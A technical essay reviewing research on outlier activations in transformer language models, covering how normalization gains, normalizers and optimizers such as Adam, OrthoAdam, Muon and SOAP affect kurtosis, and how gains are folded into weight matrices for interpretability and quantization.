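The losses of the RMSNorm models differ by less than 0.01, so they are weaker evidence than the activations. Still, clipping the outliers raised the loss slightly, while both ways of replacing their function lowered it slightly. Without gated attention, clipping at 10 or even 100 made training diverge.

The Dynamic Tanh models replace the normalizer with a tanh function applied to each coordinate separately, but they keep a learned gain for each coordinate. Their largest activation was only 32, or 53 with a gate, so per-dimension gains don't seem sufficient to produce the extreme values without a normalizer. The comparison is imperfect because these models needed a lower learning rate, and because a small maximum activation doesn't rule out a milder outlier dimension.

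Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain why training benefits from rescaling, but their colleagues on the Qwen Team have adopted the gate. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a 125-billion-parameter model with four parallel residual streams. At each sublayer, the model normalizes the four streams separately, each with its own gains, then gates and averages them. Each coordinate therefore has four gains per read, so a small gain in one stream may not remove the coordinate from the sublayer's input. The team could store the streams in 8 bits with almost no loss of quality, which it attributes to this gate and to others in the attention layers.

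### Growth of the gains and weight decay

Gains can also drift far from 1 during training. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* announcement reports that some norm gains in the earlier Qwen3 models became abnormally large. This statement directly follows a mention of the query and key norms, so it may refer to their gains, which don't multiply the residual stream.

Liu, Costello and Costello (2025) surveyed the gains of several open models in *Zero-centered Re-parameterization of LayerNorm*. The average gain of each norm was between 0 and 1 in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi-4, but reached about 300 in some norms of Gemma 3. Whatever the average, a norm's gains favor some coordinates over others only when they are unequal. Liu and colleagues found that the variance of the gains within a norm tended to increase with depth.

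One proposed explanation is that training usually applies weight decay to the weight matrices but not to the gains. The matrix applied to a norm's output can then shrink while the gain grows to compensate. This is one reason a gain's size is hard to interpret without also looking at that matrix.

Qwen3-Next applies weight decay to the gains too, but stores each gain as an offset from 1:

$$g_i = 1 + \omega_i$$

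If the model stores the gain $g_i$, weight decay pulls it toward 0. If the model stores the offset $\omega_i = g_i - 1$, decay pulls the gain toward 1. Only decay toward 1 makes the gains more equal in relative terms. For example, gains of 0.5 and 4 differ by a factor of 8. If decay shrinks the stored numbers by 10%, gains stored directly become 0.45 and 3.6, which still differ by a factor of 8. Gains stored as offsets become 0.55 and 3.7, which differ by a factor of 6.7. This may help explain why ordinary decay on the gains of OPT-125m lowered the largest activation but not the kurtosis.

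Decay toward 1 should also limit amplification more than suppression, because a gain of 0 is only 1 away from the target while a large gain can be much farther. Decay pulls about six times as hard on a gain of 7, which is 6 away, as on a gain of 0.004, which is 0.996 away.

Storing gains as offsets from 1 does not stop them from growing unless weight decay is applied to the offsets. Alibaba Cloud credits the offset form to Google's Gemma, the family with the largest gains in the survey. Liu and colleagues suspect that Gemma's training applied no decay to the offsets. They also saw negative values in Gemma 3 and took them as a sign of a problem, but if these were stored offsets, a slightly negative value would mean a gain slightly below 1.

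There is little evidence on whether this kind of decay reduces outliers. In 500-million-parameter models, Liu and colleagues found that it slightly reduced the variance of the gains, while its effect on performance was mostly within the noise. They didn't report activations. Qwen3-Next has both the offsets and the decay but still has an outlier dimension. Its successor keeps the offset form in every RMSNorm, but the Qwen Team's stated reason is to limit the growth of the gains, not to remove outliers from the stream.

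### Whether the two patterns conflict

In pre-norm models, a single norm can amplify some coordinates and suppress others. One coordinate may be very large in the residual stream and have a gain near zero, while another has an ordinary size in the stream and a gain of 5. The first would stand out only in the stream, and the second only in the sublayer's input.

The way researchers select outliers also affects which gains they find. Raman and colleagues selected coordinates that were large after multiplication by the gain, which would tend to pick out large gains even if training had assigned them at random. Qiu and colleagues found dimension 304 by its size in the stream and then looked up its gain, so their method doesn't favor large or small gains. Raman and colleagues don't list the gains at the coordinates that are largest in LLaMA's stream, so we can't tell whether LLaMA suppresses those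 coordinates in the same way.

BERT is harder to reconcile with the Qwen models because the gain at dimension 308 in Wei and colleagues' example enlarged an outlier instead of suppressing it. A plausible reason is the position of the norm. In a pre-norm model, a tiny gain nearly removes the coordinate from one sublayer's input but leaves it in the stream, where it can affect the next norm. In a post-norm model, the same gain would nearly remove the coordinate from the stream itself, so it would have little effect on the next norm unless a bias or a sublayer restored it. In layer 11 of BERT-base, dimension 381 has a small gain and the layer's largest bias, which fits this explanation.

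The outliers may also differ in kind. BERT's are sharpest on separators and punctuation, much like massive activations, while dimension 304 in the Qwen model is large on nearly every token. But placement and kind don't explain everything, since BERT-base often has small gains at dimension 308 in the norms after the MLPs, while Wei and colleagues found a large gain at that dimension in a norm after attention.

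In both patterns, the gains act on differences between coordinates, but those differences may have a source other than the gains. He et al. found that outliers still emerge in pre-norm and post-norm models trained without learned norm parameters.

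## Training models without per-dimension gains

Although nobody seems to have trained BERT without per-dimension gains to see whether outliers still form, four groups have run this test on models that predict the next token. Each used a single-scale norm, which treats all coordinates alike. Their set-ups differ in ways that affect how far the results can be compared:

| Study | Parameters | Norm without gains | Optimizers | Measure |
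|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | 200 million | One shared multiplier | Adam | Kurtosis (Gaussian: 3) |
| He and colleagues | 130 million | No learned parameters | AdamW, AdaFactor and rotated versions of both | Kurtosis of per-coordinate root mean squares (minimum: 1) |
| Kaul and colleagues | 130 million | One shared multiplier | Adam, RMSProp, SGD, OrthoAdam | Kurtosis (Gaussian: 3) |
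| Park and colleagues | 1.4 billion | One shared multiplier | Adam, Muon | Excess kurtosis (Gaussian: 0) |

These are mainly pre-norm models, in which gains can affect the residual stream only indirectly, by changing what the layers learn to write.

### Outliers without gains under Adam

Elhage and colleagues trained one model with ordinary LayerNorm and another with a norm that uses a single scale for all dimensions. The two performed equally well, and both had heavy-tailed activations. If anything, the tails were heavier in the model without per-dimension gains. Nothing in that model's equations distinguishes one coordinate from another, and rotating it after training barely changed its loss, so the preference for some coordinates must have come from training.

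They then trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applies the same rotation when it reads from the stream and reverses that rotation when it writes, so the layers all work in one basis and the stream is stored in another. In the "independent rotations" model, each read and each write has its own rotation, so no two layers share a basis. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original.

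In both models, the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. But in the shared rotation model, the activations entering the MLPs after the rotation were as heavy-tailed as in the original model. The outliers had moved to the basis in which the layers store their weights and Adam computes its updates. In the independent rotations model, only small tails remained, mostly in the early layers. A single layer seems to produce a slight bias toward some coordinates, and severe outliers appear only when many layers share a basis and reinforce the same bias.

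Elhage and colleagues ruled out LayerNorm as the source of their outliers and suspected Adam, though they acknowledged that they had reached Adam by elimination and that another mechanism could be involved. Their experiment kept the normalizer, so it shows that outliers can form without gains or mean subtraction, but not that they can form without normalization.

He et al. also found outliers in models whose norm has no learned parameters. They used AdamW to train models with 6 layers and 768 coordinates on about 330 million tokens of computer code. Outliers also appeared with LayerNorm and RMSNorm, and in post-norm models. Of the variants compared, the parameter-free norm had the highest kurtosis in the residual stream entering the second layer.

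(The reported increase is more than four orders of magnitude from initialization to the peak. The measure can only range from 1 to 768 in a model of this width, so the increase is presumably counted from the minimum of 1.)

### Removing the normalizer

The next step was to take out the normalizer too. This is difficult because transformers without norms usually train badly, and a model that learns less might have fewer outliers for that reason alone. He and colleagues designed a replacement, the Outlier Protected block, that trains about as well as a pre-norm block. It has no norms on the residual stream and scales down what each sublayer writes:

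$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \beta\,F(h), \qquad \beta < 1$$

To keep attention stable, it normalizes the queries and keys inside each attention layer.

On a collection of books, the block matched ordinary pre-norm models, with a perplexity of 18.9 against 19.1 at 100 million parameters and equal perplexity at 320 million and 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion parameters, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in the worst pre-norm layer and at around 20 in the worst layer with the block. At 7 billion parameters, after 6 billion tokens, kurtosis averaged over the layers exceeded 600 in the pre-norm model and peaked below 10 with the block.

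Removing the norms greatly reduces outliers, even under Adam, but removing only the gains does not, so the normalizer is a more likely cause than the gains. Qiu and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the normalizer with a tanh function but kept the gains.

The new block also scales down the sublayers' writes, which could account for some of the improvement in this comparison. When He and colleagues made that change alone in a 1.2-billion-parameter pre-norm model, peak kurtosis fell about tenfold but remained higher than with the new block, so the scaling doesn't account for the whole improvement. In another test, adding a LayerNorm before the unembedding in a model that otherwise had none raised kurtosis in the last few blocks and left it mostly unchanged in earlier ones. A LayerNorm has both a normalizer and gains, so this test doesn't show which of them caused the increase.

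Why would a normalizer that treats all directions alike encourage a few huge coordinates? He and colleagues relate outliers to how similar different tokens' vectors are. Suppose that $X$ is a matrix with one row for each of $n$ tokens and one column for each of $d$ coordinates, and that every row has length $\sqrt{d}$. The sum of the squared entries of $X^\top X$, which compares coordinates, equals the sum of the squared entries of $XX^\top$, which compares tokens. Dividing both sums by $n^2 d$ gives

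$$\text{Kurt}(X) + \frac{1}{n^2 d}\sum_{i \neq j}\big(X^\top X\big)_{ij}^2 = d \cdot \overline{\cos^2}$$

where $\text{Kurt}$ is their measure and $\overline{\cos^2}$ is the average squared cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens. The second term on the left can't be negative, so kurtosis can't exceed $d \cdot \overline{\cos^2}$. If the tokens' vectors are mostly unrelated, this limit is close to 1. If they nearly all point the same way, it is close to $d$.

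In the pre-norm model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the most extreme outliers also had the most similar tokens. Their average similarity peaked above 0.8, which puts the limit on kurtosis at 1,300 or more in a stream of 2,048 coordinates. Kurtosis and similarity also rose and fell together during training, and removing the norms lowered both.

This doesn't establish that similarity comes first, because an outlier dimension makes tokens similar by itself. If one coordinate is 60 on every token and the other 2,047 are unrelated values with magnitudes around 1, the cosine similarity between any two tokens is about 0.64. He and colleagues also acknowledge that the argument is not rigorous, because greater similarity could increase the second term on the left instead of the kurtosis.

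The identity also doesn't explain why the large direction would lie along a coordinate. A parameter-free normalizer can't explain this either, but Adam can. He et al. suggest that extreme outliers come from the combination of pre-norm layers and Adam-like optimizers. On this view, normalization favors a few dominant directions, and Adam aligns them with coordinates.

### Varying the gains and the optimizer together

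If Adam's bias toward the coordinate axes is enough to produce outliers, it could hide any effect of the gains. Isolating their effect requires removing that bias, then training models with and without gains. Kaul and colleagues did this, although they were mainly trying to eliminate outliers.

The optimizer OrthoAdam gives each parameter array its own fixed random rotation. It rotates the gradient, applies Adam's rule, and rotates the resulting step back. Suppose the gradient for two parameters is $(4, 0.1)$. Without the rotation, Adam's first step divides each gradient by its own magnitude, so both parameters move equally far. With a 45-degree rotation, the gradient becomes about $(2.8, 2.9)$. Adam takes equal steps in the rotated coordinates, which rotate back to a step of about $(1.4, 0)$ times the learning rate, so the parameter with the tiny gradient barely moves. Because each parameter's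 step no longer depends on its own gradient history alone, nothing in Adam's rule specifically favors the stored coordinates.

Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters and 768 coordinates on web text. These models also used a modified softmax, which adds 1 to the denominator so that a head can ignore every token. The table gives the kurtosis of the residual stream, averaged over layers:

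| Norm | Adam | OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 244.7 | 188.4 |
| RMSNorm with per-dimension gains | 230.4 | 380.9 |
| RMSNorm with a single scale | 140.0 | 3.0 |

Perplexity was between 26.5 and 26.8 in all six models, so the differences in kurtosis don't reflect how well the models learned.

Under Adam, replacing RMSNorm's gains with a single scale reduced kurtosis from 230.4 to 140.0, or by about 40%. This overstates the change in the activations, because kurtosis uses fourth powers. A single coordinate would have to be about 30 times as large as the others to produce the first value, and about 24 times as large to produce the second. The other studies found no reduction, and He and colleagues found the highest kurtosis without gains. Removing gains therefore has no consistent benefit under Adam.

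When trained with OrthoAdam, the model with a single scale has the kurtosis of a Gaussian, while the same model with per-dimension gains has a kurtosis of 380.9. One coordinate about 43 times the size of the rest would produce a kurtosis that high. The model with LayerNorm, which also has gains, has severe outliers too. So in these models, either Adam or the gains can sustain outliers alone, and the outliers disappear only when both are removed.

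GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, and Kaul and colleagues measured the residual stream just after each addition, so the large values do not come simply from multiplying by large gains. When the model had gains, its layers learned to write much more into some coordinates than others.

The gradient formula for pre-norm suggests how this could happen. A large gain increases the gradients of the weights that write to its coordinate. Adam divides out much of that difference, but OrthoAdam mostly preserves it, so those weights can take larger steps under OrthoAdam. This could explain why RMSNorm's gains are associated with higher kurtosis under OrthoAdam than under Adam, but LayerNorm shows the reverse. Nobody has tested the explanation.

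### How much weight the comparison can bear

Each cell in the table comes from a single run of 40,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens. Kurtosis can vary a lot between runs that differ only in their random seed, as it did when Bondarenko and colleagues trained OPT-125m twice. A difference like 230.4 against 140.0 could be partly noise, but noise is a much less plausible explanation for 380.9 against 3.0, especially since the LayerNorm model also kept its outliers.

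The runs were also short. When Kaul and colleagues trained the same kind of outlier-free model for longer, 320,000 steps, its kurtosis ended up at 10.1 on the first token and 7.3 on the others, which is still low but above the Gaussian value of 3. Larger versions, with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters, stayed at about 3. They didn't repeat the test of OrthoAdam with gains in longer runs or at larger sizes, so the evidence that gains sustain outliers under OrthoAdam comes only from the short runs.

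The softmax matters as well. With OrthoAdam, a single scale and the ordinary softmax, kurtosis rose from 3.0 back to 323.0. Here outliers form without either gains or Adam's usual preference for coordinates. The short runs don't separate the first token from the rest, but the long ones do. All the models in this table have a single-scale norm:

| Softmax and optimizer | Kurtosis on the first token | Kurtosis on other tokens |
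|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Modified softmax, Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| Ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| Modified softmax, OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 |

With the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam removed most of the kurtosis on later tokens but little on the first. The kurtosis of 323.0 therefore probably comes mostly from a massive activation on the first token, not from an outlier dimension. Attention heads can use this activation when no other token is relevant to them, and the modified softmax makes it unnecessary.

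The effects of OrthoAdam and the modified softmax are not separate in every architecture. In a LLaMA-style model of the same size, replacing Adam with OrthoAdam barely changed kurtosis on later tokens, which went from 170.0 to 169.5. It fell to 6.9 only when Kaul and colleagues also modified the softmax. They conclude that outlier activations and attention to the first token are separate problems, but this result suggests that the two can interact.

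It is also unclear which tokens account for the crucial score of 380.9. The model with that score used the modified softmax, and its attention favored the first token only 2.5% of the time, so a massive activation there would have served little purpose. The long Adam run with the modified softmax also had similar kurtosis on the first token and on later ones. Both results make it more likely that the gains sustained a true outlier dimension, but separate figures for the first token would settle the question.

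### Models trained with SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) doesn't rescale each parameter's gradient separately, so it gives a simpler test of Adam's role. Kaul and colleagues trained their single-scale model with four standard optimizers, using the modified softmax in every run. They trained the SGD models for eight times as many steps because SGD converges slowly.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
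|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |

RMSProp rescales each parameter's gradient as Adam does but has no momentum (a running average of past gradients). SGD with momentum does not do this rescaling. Only the optimizers that rescale gave high kurtosis, so the rescaling seems to produce the outliers in these models, although momentum may make them worse.

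Training with SGD without momentum gave a much higher perplexity, so it might have produced few outliers because the model had learned little. That can't explain the result for SGD with momentum, which reached a lower perplexity than Adam because it trained for longer.

But none of these SGD models had per-dimension gains, so the results don't show that SGD would prevent outliers in a standard transformer. Outliers largely disappear without both gains and Adam, which is the same condition as OrthoAdam with a single scale. If gains can sustain outliers under OrthoAdam because they make some gradients larger, they might do so under SGD as well.

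He and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on a small image classifier made of MLP layers, where the two optimizers converge at similar speeds. SGD again gave milder outliers. The network had six pre-norm layers, but it is unclear from the description whether their norms had gains. Because the network had no attention, the result provides little evidence about attention's role in the problem.

### Muon and the single-scale norm

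Park and colleagues ran a similar test at ten times the scale. They trained LLaMA-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that works on whole matrices. If the averaged gradient of a weight matrix has the singular value decomposition $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon's update approximates $UV^\top$, whose singular values are all equal. Rotating the stream's basis by $R$ changes $G$ to $RG$ and the update to $RUV^\top$, which is the old update rotated by $R$. Muon therefore doesn't single out individual coordinates.

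Adam remained in charge of the embeddings in most runs, because Muon slowed training when it handled those too. To stop outliers from spreading out of the embeddings, Park and colleagues could add a learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the unembedding, which mix the coordinates. They call this an embedding projection. The results separate most of the ingredients:

| Optimizer for the layers | Optimizer for the embeddings | Norm | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
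|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | Per-dimension gains | No | 1,818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon | Adam | Per-dimension gains | No | 1,575.12 | 11.4 |
| Muon | Muon | Per-dimension gains | No | 361.35 | 11.7 |
| Muon | Adam | Per-dimension gains | Yes | 703.23 | 12.3 |
| Muon | Adam | Single scale | No | 66.69 | 11.2 |
| Muon | Adam | Single scale | Yes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Changing the optimizer for the layers reduced excess kurtosis by only 13%. Replacing the per-dimension gains with a single scale then reduced it by a factor of 24, from 1,575.12 to 66.69. With the embedding projection, the same replacement reduced it from 703.23 to almost zero. The model with gains still had an excess kurtosis of 361.35 when Muon also trained the embeddings.

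This agrees with what Kaul and colleagues found under OrthoAdam. Using an optimizer that treats all coordinates alike is not enough to prevent outliers if the norms have gains, and removing the gains then greatly reduces them. The agreement is more convincing because the two groups used different optimizers and models of very different sizes. Park and colleagues also trained the model with all three changes on a trillion tokens, and its kurtosis stayed low throughout.

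The table has no model trained with Adam and a single-scale norm, so it can't show whether removing gains would have helped under Adam. Park and colleagues cite He and colleagues as evidence that a parameter-free norm prevents outliers, but He and colleagues found the highest kurtosis with such a norm.

The choice of optimizer is another reason not to credit the gains with the entire drop from 1,575.12 to 66.69. Muon is meant for matrices, and researchers usually train vectors, such as gains, with Adam. If Park and colleagues did the same, replacing the gains with a single number also removed one of the last places where Adam could treat coordinates separately. The drop would then show the effect of gains trained with Adam.

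The paper's activation plots show the inputs to attention and MLP layers, which the gains have already multiplied in a pre-norm model. If kurtosis was also measured there, part of its drop may come from removing that multiplication, and the residual stream itself may have changed less. Kaul and colleagues measured the stream directly, so their comparison doesn't have this problem.

Unlike Kaul and colleagues, Park and colleagues trained an outlier-free model without modifying the softmax. Some of its heads still concentrated on the first token, but it had no massive activations. In the model trained with Adam, these heads used large values in a few coordinates to give most other tokens strongly negative scores. In the outlier-free model, the scores were more balanced and many coordinates contributed to them. Since softmax depends only on differences between scores, a head can ignore most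 tokens without any one coordinate becoming very large. The pressure for heads to do nothing can therefore encourage outliers, but doesn't by itself require them.

### A model with gains and few outliers

One result points the other way. He and colleagues trained OPT-125m on about 12 billion tokens with SOAP, an optimizer that also applies Adam's rule in a rotated basis. OrthoAdam picks its rotations at random and keeps them fixed, while SOAP computes them from the gradients and updates them during training. The pre-norm model had ordinary LayerNorms with gains, and the Outlier Protected model had no norms on the stream. The table gives their measure, which has a minimum of 1, averaged over layers:

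| Training set-up | Pre-norm with LayerNorm | Outlier Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Default AdamW settings | 25.6 | 3.6 |
| Without dropout | 46.7 | 7.1 |
| Also with a higher learning rate | 61.4 | 12.0 |
| Also with a larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 6.0 |
| SOAP instead, with the original $\epsilon$ | 5.1 | 1.2 |

(Adam adds the constant $\epsilon$ to its divisor, so a larger value weakens its separate rescaling of each parameter's gradient.)

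With SOAP, the pre-norm model's kurtosis fell from 61.4 to 5.1 even though it kept its gains. This may not contradict the OrthoAdam result, where models with gains stayed at 188.4 or higher, because SOAP seems to have made the outliers considerably weaker without eliminating them. If one of OPT-125m's 768 coordinates were responsible for the whole score, it would have to be about 17 times as large as the others to give 61.4, and about 8 times as large to give 5.1.

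The difference between the two measures can't explain the disagreement, because they roughly agree when a coordinate is large on most tokens. SOAP's rotations might prevent gains from having the effect they have under OrthoAdam, or the OrthoAdam result might be specific to that setup. A SOAP run on the same model with a single-scale norm would show how much of the remaining 5.1 comes from the gains. The Outlier Protected model's 1.2 doesn't show this, because that model also lacks the normalizer.

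In separate 130-million-parameter models with the parameter-free norm, He and colleagues found that rotating the basis reduced outliers for both AdamW and AdaFactor, a related optimizer that uses less memory. This is evidence that Adam-like optimizers contribute to outliers, but it can't resolve the disagreement either, because those models had no gains.

### The cost of dropping gains

Models seem to perform about as well with a single-scale norm as with per-dimension gains. Elhage and colleagues found that their models performed identically with and without gains. Kaul and colleagues measured a perplexity of 26.6 both with and without gains under Adam, and 26.7 with gains and 26.8 without them under OrthoAdam. When Park and colleagues removed the gains from their models trained with Muon, perplexity fell from 11.4 to 11.2 and the average score on ten benchmarks rose from 41.5 to 41.8. These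 differences are small and come from single runs, so they don't show that a single scale is better, but they give no sign that it makes models much worse.

Removing the learned shared multiplier too can harm training more than removing only the per-dimension gains. Park and colleagues tried holding the multiplier constant instead of learning it. One value made the activations too small at the start and slowed training, while a larger one made training unstable later. They therefore kept one learned multiplier per norm.

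In *Parametric or Nonparametric RMSNorm?*, lucaslingle trained LLaMA-style models with and without learned gains. The models had 28 layers and 3,584 coordinates, and were trained on about 105 billion tokens with AdamW, using the best learning rate found for each version. The lowest loss was 2.240 with gains and 2.253 without, so perplexity was about 1.3% higher without them. The matrix after each norm could absorb the gains, so they presumably help by making training easier. lucaslingle also reports that earlier work on OLMoE and ST-MoE, which send each token through only some of their MLPs, favored norms with learned gains.

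The 1.3% penalty comes from removing every learned parameter from the norm, so it doesn't measure the effect of replacing per-dimension gains with a single learned scale. A test at this size comparing per-dimension gains, one learned scale and no scale would show whether training benefits from scaling coordinates separately or only from adjusting the overall size.

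## Folding gains into adjacent weights

Researchers can remove the gains from a trained pre-norm model without retraining it or changing its outputs. Each gain multiplies one coordinate just before a weight matrix multiplies the whole vector, so they can multiply the gain into the matrix's weights for that coordinate instead. This is called folding, and it is routine in interpretability and compression. Because folding changes the gains but not the outputs, the size of a gain alone reveals little about a pre-norm model.

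### The procedure

Write $n(x)$ for the normalizer's output, $W$ for a matrix that reads the norm's output, and $c$ for the bias that follows that matrix. Then

$$W\big(g \odot n(x) + b\big) + c = \big(W\,\text{diag}(g)\big)\,n(x) + \big(Wb + c\big)$$

On the right side, the norm consists of the normalizer alone. Folding multiplies column $i$ of $W$ by $g_i$, and the norm's bias becomes part of the layer's bias. (Papers that write vectors as rows scale the rows of the matrix instead.)

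For example, take RMSNorm with $x = (3, 4)$, $g = (0.5, 4)$ and no bias. The root mean square of $x$ is $5/\sqrt 2$, so $n(x) = \sqrt 2\,(0.6, 0.8)$. Applying the gains first and the matrix second gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\sqrt 2\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ 3.2 \end{pmatrix} = \sqrt 2\begin{pmatrix} 6.7 \\ 13.7 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 9.48 \\ 19.37 \end{pmatrix}$$

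and the folded matrix gives the same result in one step:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 8 \\ 1.5 & 16 \end{pmatrix}\sqrt 2\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \sqrt 2\begin{pmatrix} 6.7 \\ 13.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the norm also had a bias of $(0, 1)$, both versions would add $Wb = (2, 4)$.

Every matrix that reads the norm's output has to absorb the gains. These are the query, key and value matrices for the norm before attention, and the MLP's input matrices for the norm before the MLP. Recent models have two MLP input matrices, called "up" and "gate". *DFRot* (2024) lists these five matrices for LLaMA. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, the router that chooses the MLPs usually reads the same norm's output, so it must absorb the gains too. The unembedding absorbs the gains of the last norm.

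Folding code can easily miss a matrix that reads the norm's output, and that matrix would then receive its input without the gains and compute a different result. Pavlov (2026), in *Influence-Inspired Spectral Rotations for Extreme Low-Bit LLM Quantization*, describes checking folding code against the layout of Laguna-XS.2, a 33-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The code had overlooked a gate inside attention that also reads the norm's output.

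Two other details can cause errors. Some models have no bias $c$ to hold $Wb$. For these, the *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* in TransformerLens, an interpretability library, creates a bias of zeros and adds $Wb$ to it. Some models also store each gain as an offset from 1. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) notes that Gemma 2 does this. The matrix then has to absorb $1 + \gamma_i$, and the stored number must be set to 0, not 1.

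### Turning LayerNorm into RMSNorm

We can also fold LayerNorm's mean subtraction into weight matrices, but into the ones that write to the stream. If everything that enters the stream has a mean of zero, the stream does too, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Subtracting the stream's mean then does nothing.

To arrange this, we replace each writing matrix $W$ with $PW$, where $P$ is the mean-subtracting matrix from the earlier formula for LayerNorm. This subtracts each column's mean from its entries, so a column $(1, 3)$ becomes $(-1, 1)$. We must do the same to the output biases, token embeddings and any position embeddings. The stream vector $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ from the four-coordinate example then becomes $(-3, -3, 3, 3)$, and RMSNorm without gains turns it into $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$, the same result LayerNorm gave for the original vector.

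*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) converts LayerNorm transformers to gain-free RMSNorm by folding the gains and centring the linear layers that feed each norm, so that their outputs have a mean of zero. *RoSTE* (2025) does the same for the Pythia models. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, work out when LayerNorm can be converted to RMSNorm in an arbitrary network. They trace the norm's input backwards through additions and multiplications by a single number, checking each branch of an addition separately. The conversion works if every path ends at a linear layer, which they can centre, or at something that already has a mean of zero. It fails if a path first reaches a nonlinear operation such as ReLU. Many common architectures meet this condition, and switching to RMSNorm made them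 2 to 12% faster without changing their predictions.

The converted model computes the same function but may train differently. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small update to each weight matrix. LayerNorm in the original model discards any part of an update that only shifts the mean of the stream, but in the converted model that part changes the root mean square in every later norm. The two models can therefore learn different functions from the same kind of update. Guo and colleagues avoid this by keeping the centring as a step in the computation during training, so the optimizer still adjusts the original weights using the original gradients.

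TransformerLens can also centre the matrices applied to a LayerNorm's output, as a separate, optional simplification. The normalized vector has a mean of zero, so the component of each row along the all-ones direction does not affect the output. In an RMSNorm model the mean is generally not zero, and this step should be turned off, according to the documentation.

### Tied embeddings

Many smaller models save memory by using one matrix $E$, with a row for each token, as both the embedding and the unembedding. Folding the last norm's gains into the unembedding changes it to $E\,\text{diag}(g)$, but the embedding must remain $E$, so the model then needs two matrices. In GPT-2 Small, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 coordinates, the second matrix adds roughly 39 million parameters to the original 124 million.

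Ashkboos and colleagues' conversion centres the embedding and rescales the unembedding, so it also breaks the tie between them. A rotation $R$ of every token's vector would preserve the tie, because both matrices would become $ER^\top$. Folding unequal gains into the unembedding makes the two matrices differ. A rotated model that has to keep one shared matrix could replace the last norm's gains with the full matrix $R\,\text{diag}(g)\,R^\top$, which adds one matrix multiplication per token. This matrix rotates the vector back, applies the gains and returns the result to the rotated basis that $ER^\top$ requires.

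### Why interpretability researchers fold

Much of interpretability is tracing how one part of a model affects another through the residual stream. If an attention head writes a vector $v$ and an MLP neuron reads the stream with weights $w$, then $\sum_i w_i g_i v_i$ measures how strongly the head drives the neuron, up to the normalizer's overall scale, where $g_i$ are the gains between them. Folding replaces each $w_i$ with $w_i g_i$, so the dot product of the neuron's new weights with $v$ gives the same measure. TransformerLens folds by default partly for this reason.

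*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the mean subtraction, gain and bias can all move into neighbouring layers, but the division that sets the overall scale can't, because its divisor differs from token to token. Researchers often treat the divisor as a constant anyway. In GPT-2 Small, this caused errors of about half the typical effect size in estimates of each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's score.

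Baroni and colleagues replaced the divisor with a fixed number in one norm after another while fine-tuning the model, which turned each norm into a linear operation. For GPT-2 XL, the loss on held-out web text was 2.505, compared with 2.480 for a model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its norms. Replacing all the divisors at once without that fine-tuning ruins the model, so this method changes what the model computes, unlike folding.

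### Why compression methods fold

Compression methods fold gains because it makes rotating the stream exact. Once the gains are gone, all that is left in the norm is a normalizer that commutes with rotations. To rotate the stream by $R$, we multiply everything that writes to it by $R$ and replace each matrix that reads from it with $W\,\text{diag}(g)\,R^\top$. Then

$$W\,\text{diag}(g)\,R^\top n(Rx) = W\,\text{diag}(g)\,R^\top R\,n(x) = W\,\text{diag}(g)\,n(x)$$

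We can check this with the same numbers and the 45-degree rotation used earlier. The rotated input is $(-0.71, 4.95)$, which the normalizer turns into $(-0.2, 1.4)$. The new matrix gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} -7.5 & 8.5 \\ -14.5 & 17.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -0.2 \\ 1.4 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 9.48 \\ 19.37 \end{pmatrix}$$

as before. If we had left the gains in the norm and rotated only $W$, the answer would have been about $(11.95, 27.79)$.

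Ashkboos and colleagues prove the general version for a whole transformer. The rotation has to include everything that enters the stream, such as the biases of the writing matrices. For a vision transformer, *GLF-Q* also lists the class token and position embeddings. These changes happen once, before the model runs, so they add no computation at run time.

SliceGPT uses folding to make the residual stream narrower. It rotates the stream so that its variance is concentrated in the first coordinates, then deletes the last ones. In a planned comparison, deleting the smallest coordinates of the original basis raised perplexity into the thousands after only a few deletions. With the rotation, LLaMA-2 70B kept 99% of its score on a set of standard tasks after up to 25% of its parameters were removed.

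The best rotation differed from block to block. Neighbouring blocks with rotations $Q_{\ell-1}$ and $Q_\ell$ use different bases, so Ashkboos and colleagues insert the matrix $Q_{\ell-1}^\top Q_\ell$ into the skip path to convert between them. This matrix can't be folded into a neighbouring weight matrix, so the model has to apply it at run time.

*QuaRot* uses a single rotation for the whole stream, built from a random Hadamard matrix. The entries of this matrix have equal magnitude, so the rotation spreads every coordinate over all the others, which makes the activations much easier to store in few bits. With weights, activations and stored keys and values all in 4 bits, the perplexity of LLaMA-2 70B rose by at most 0.47.

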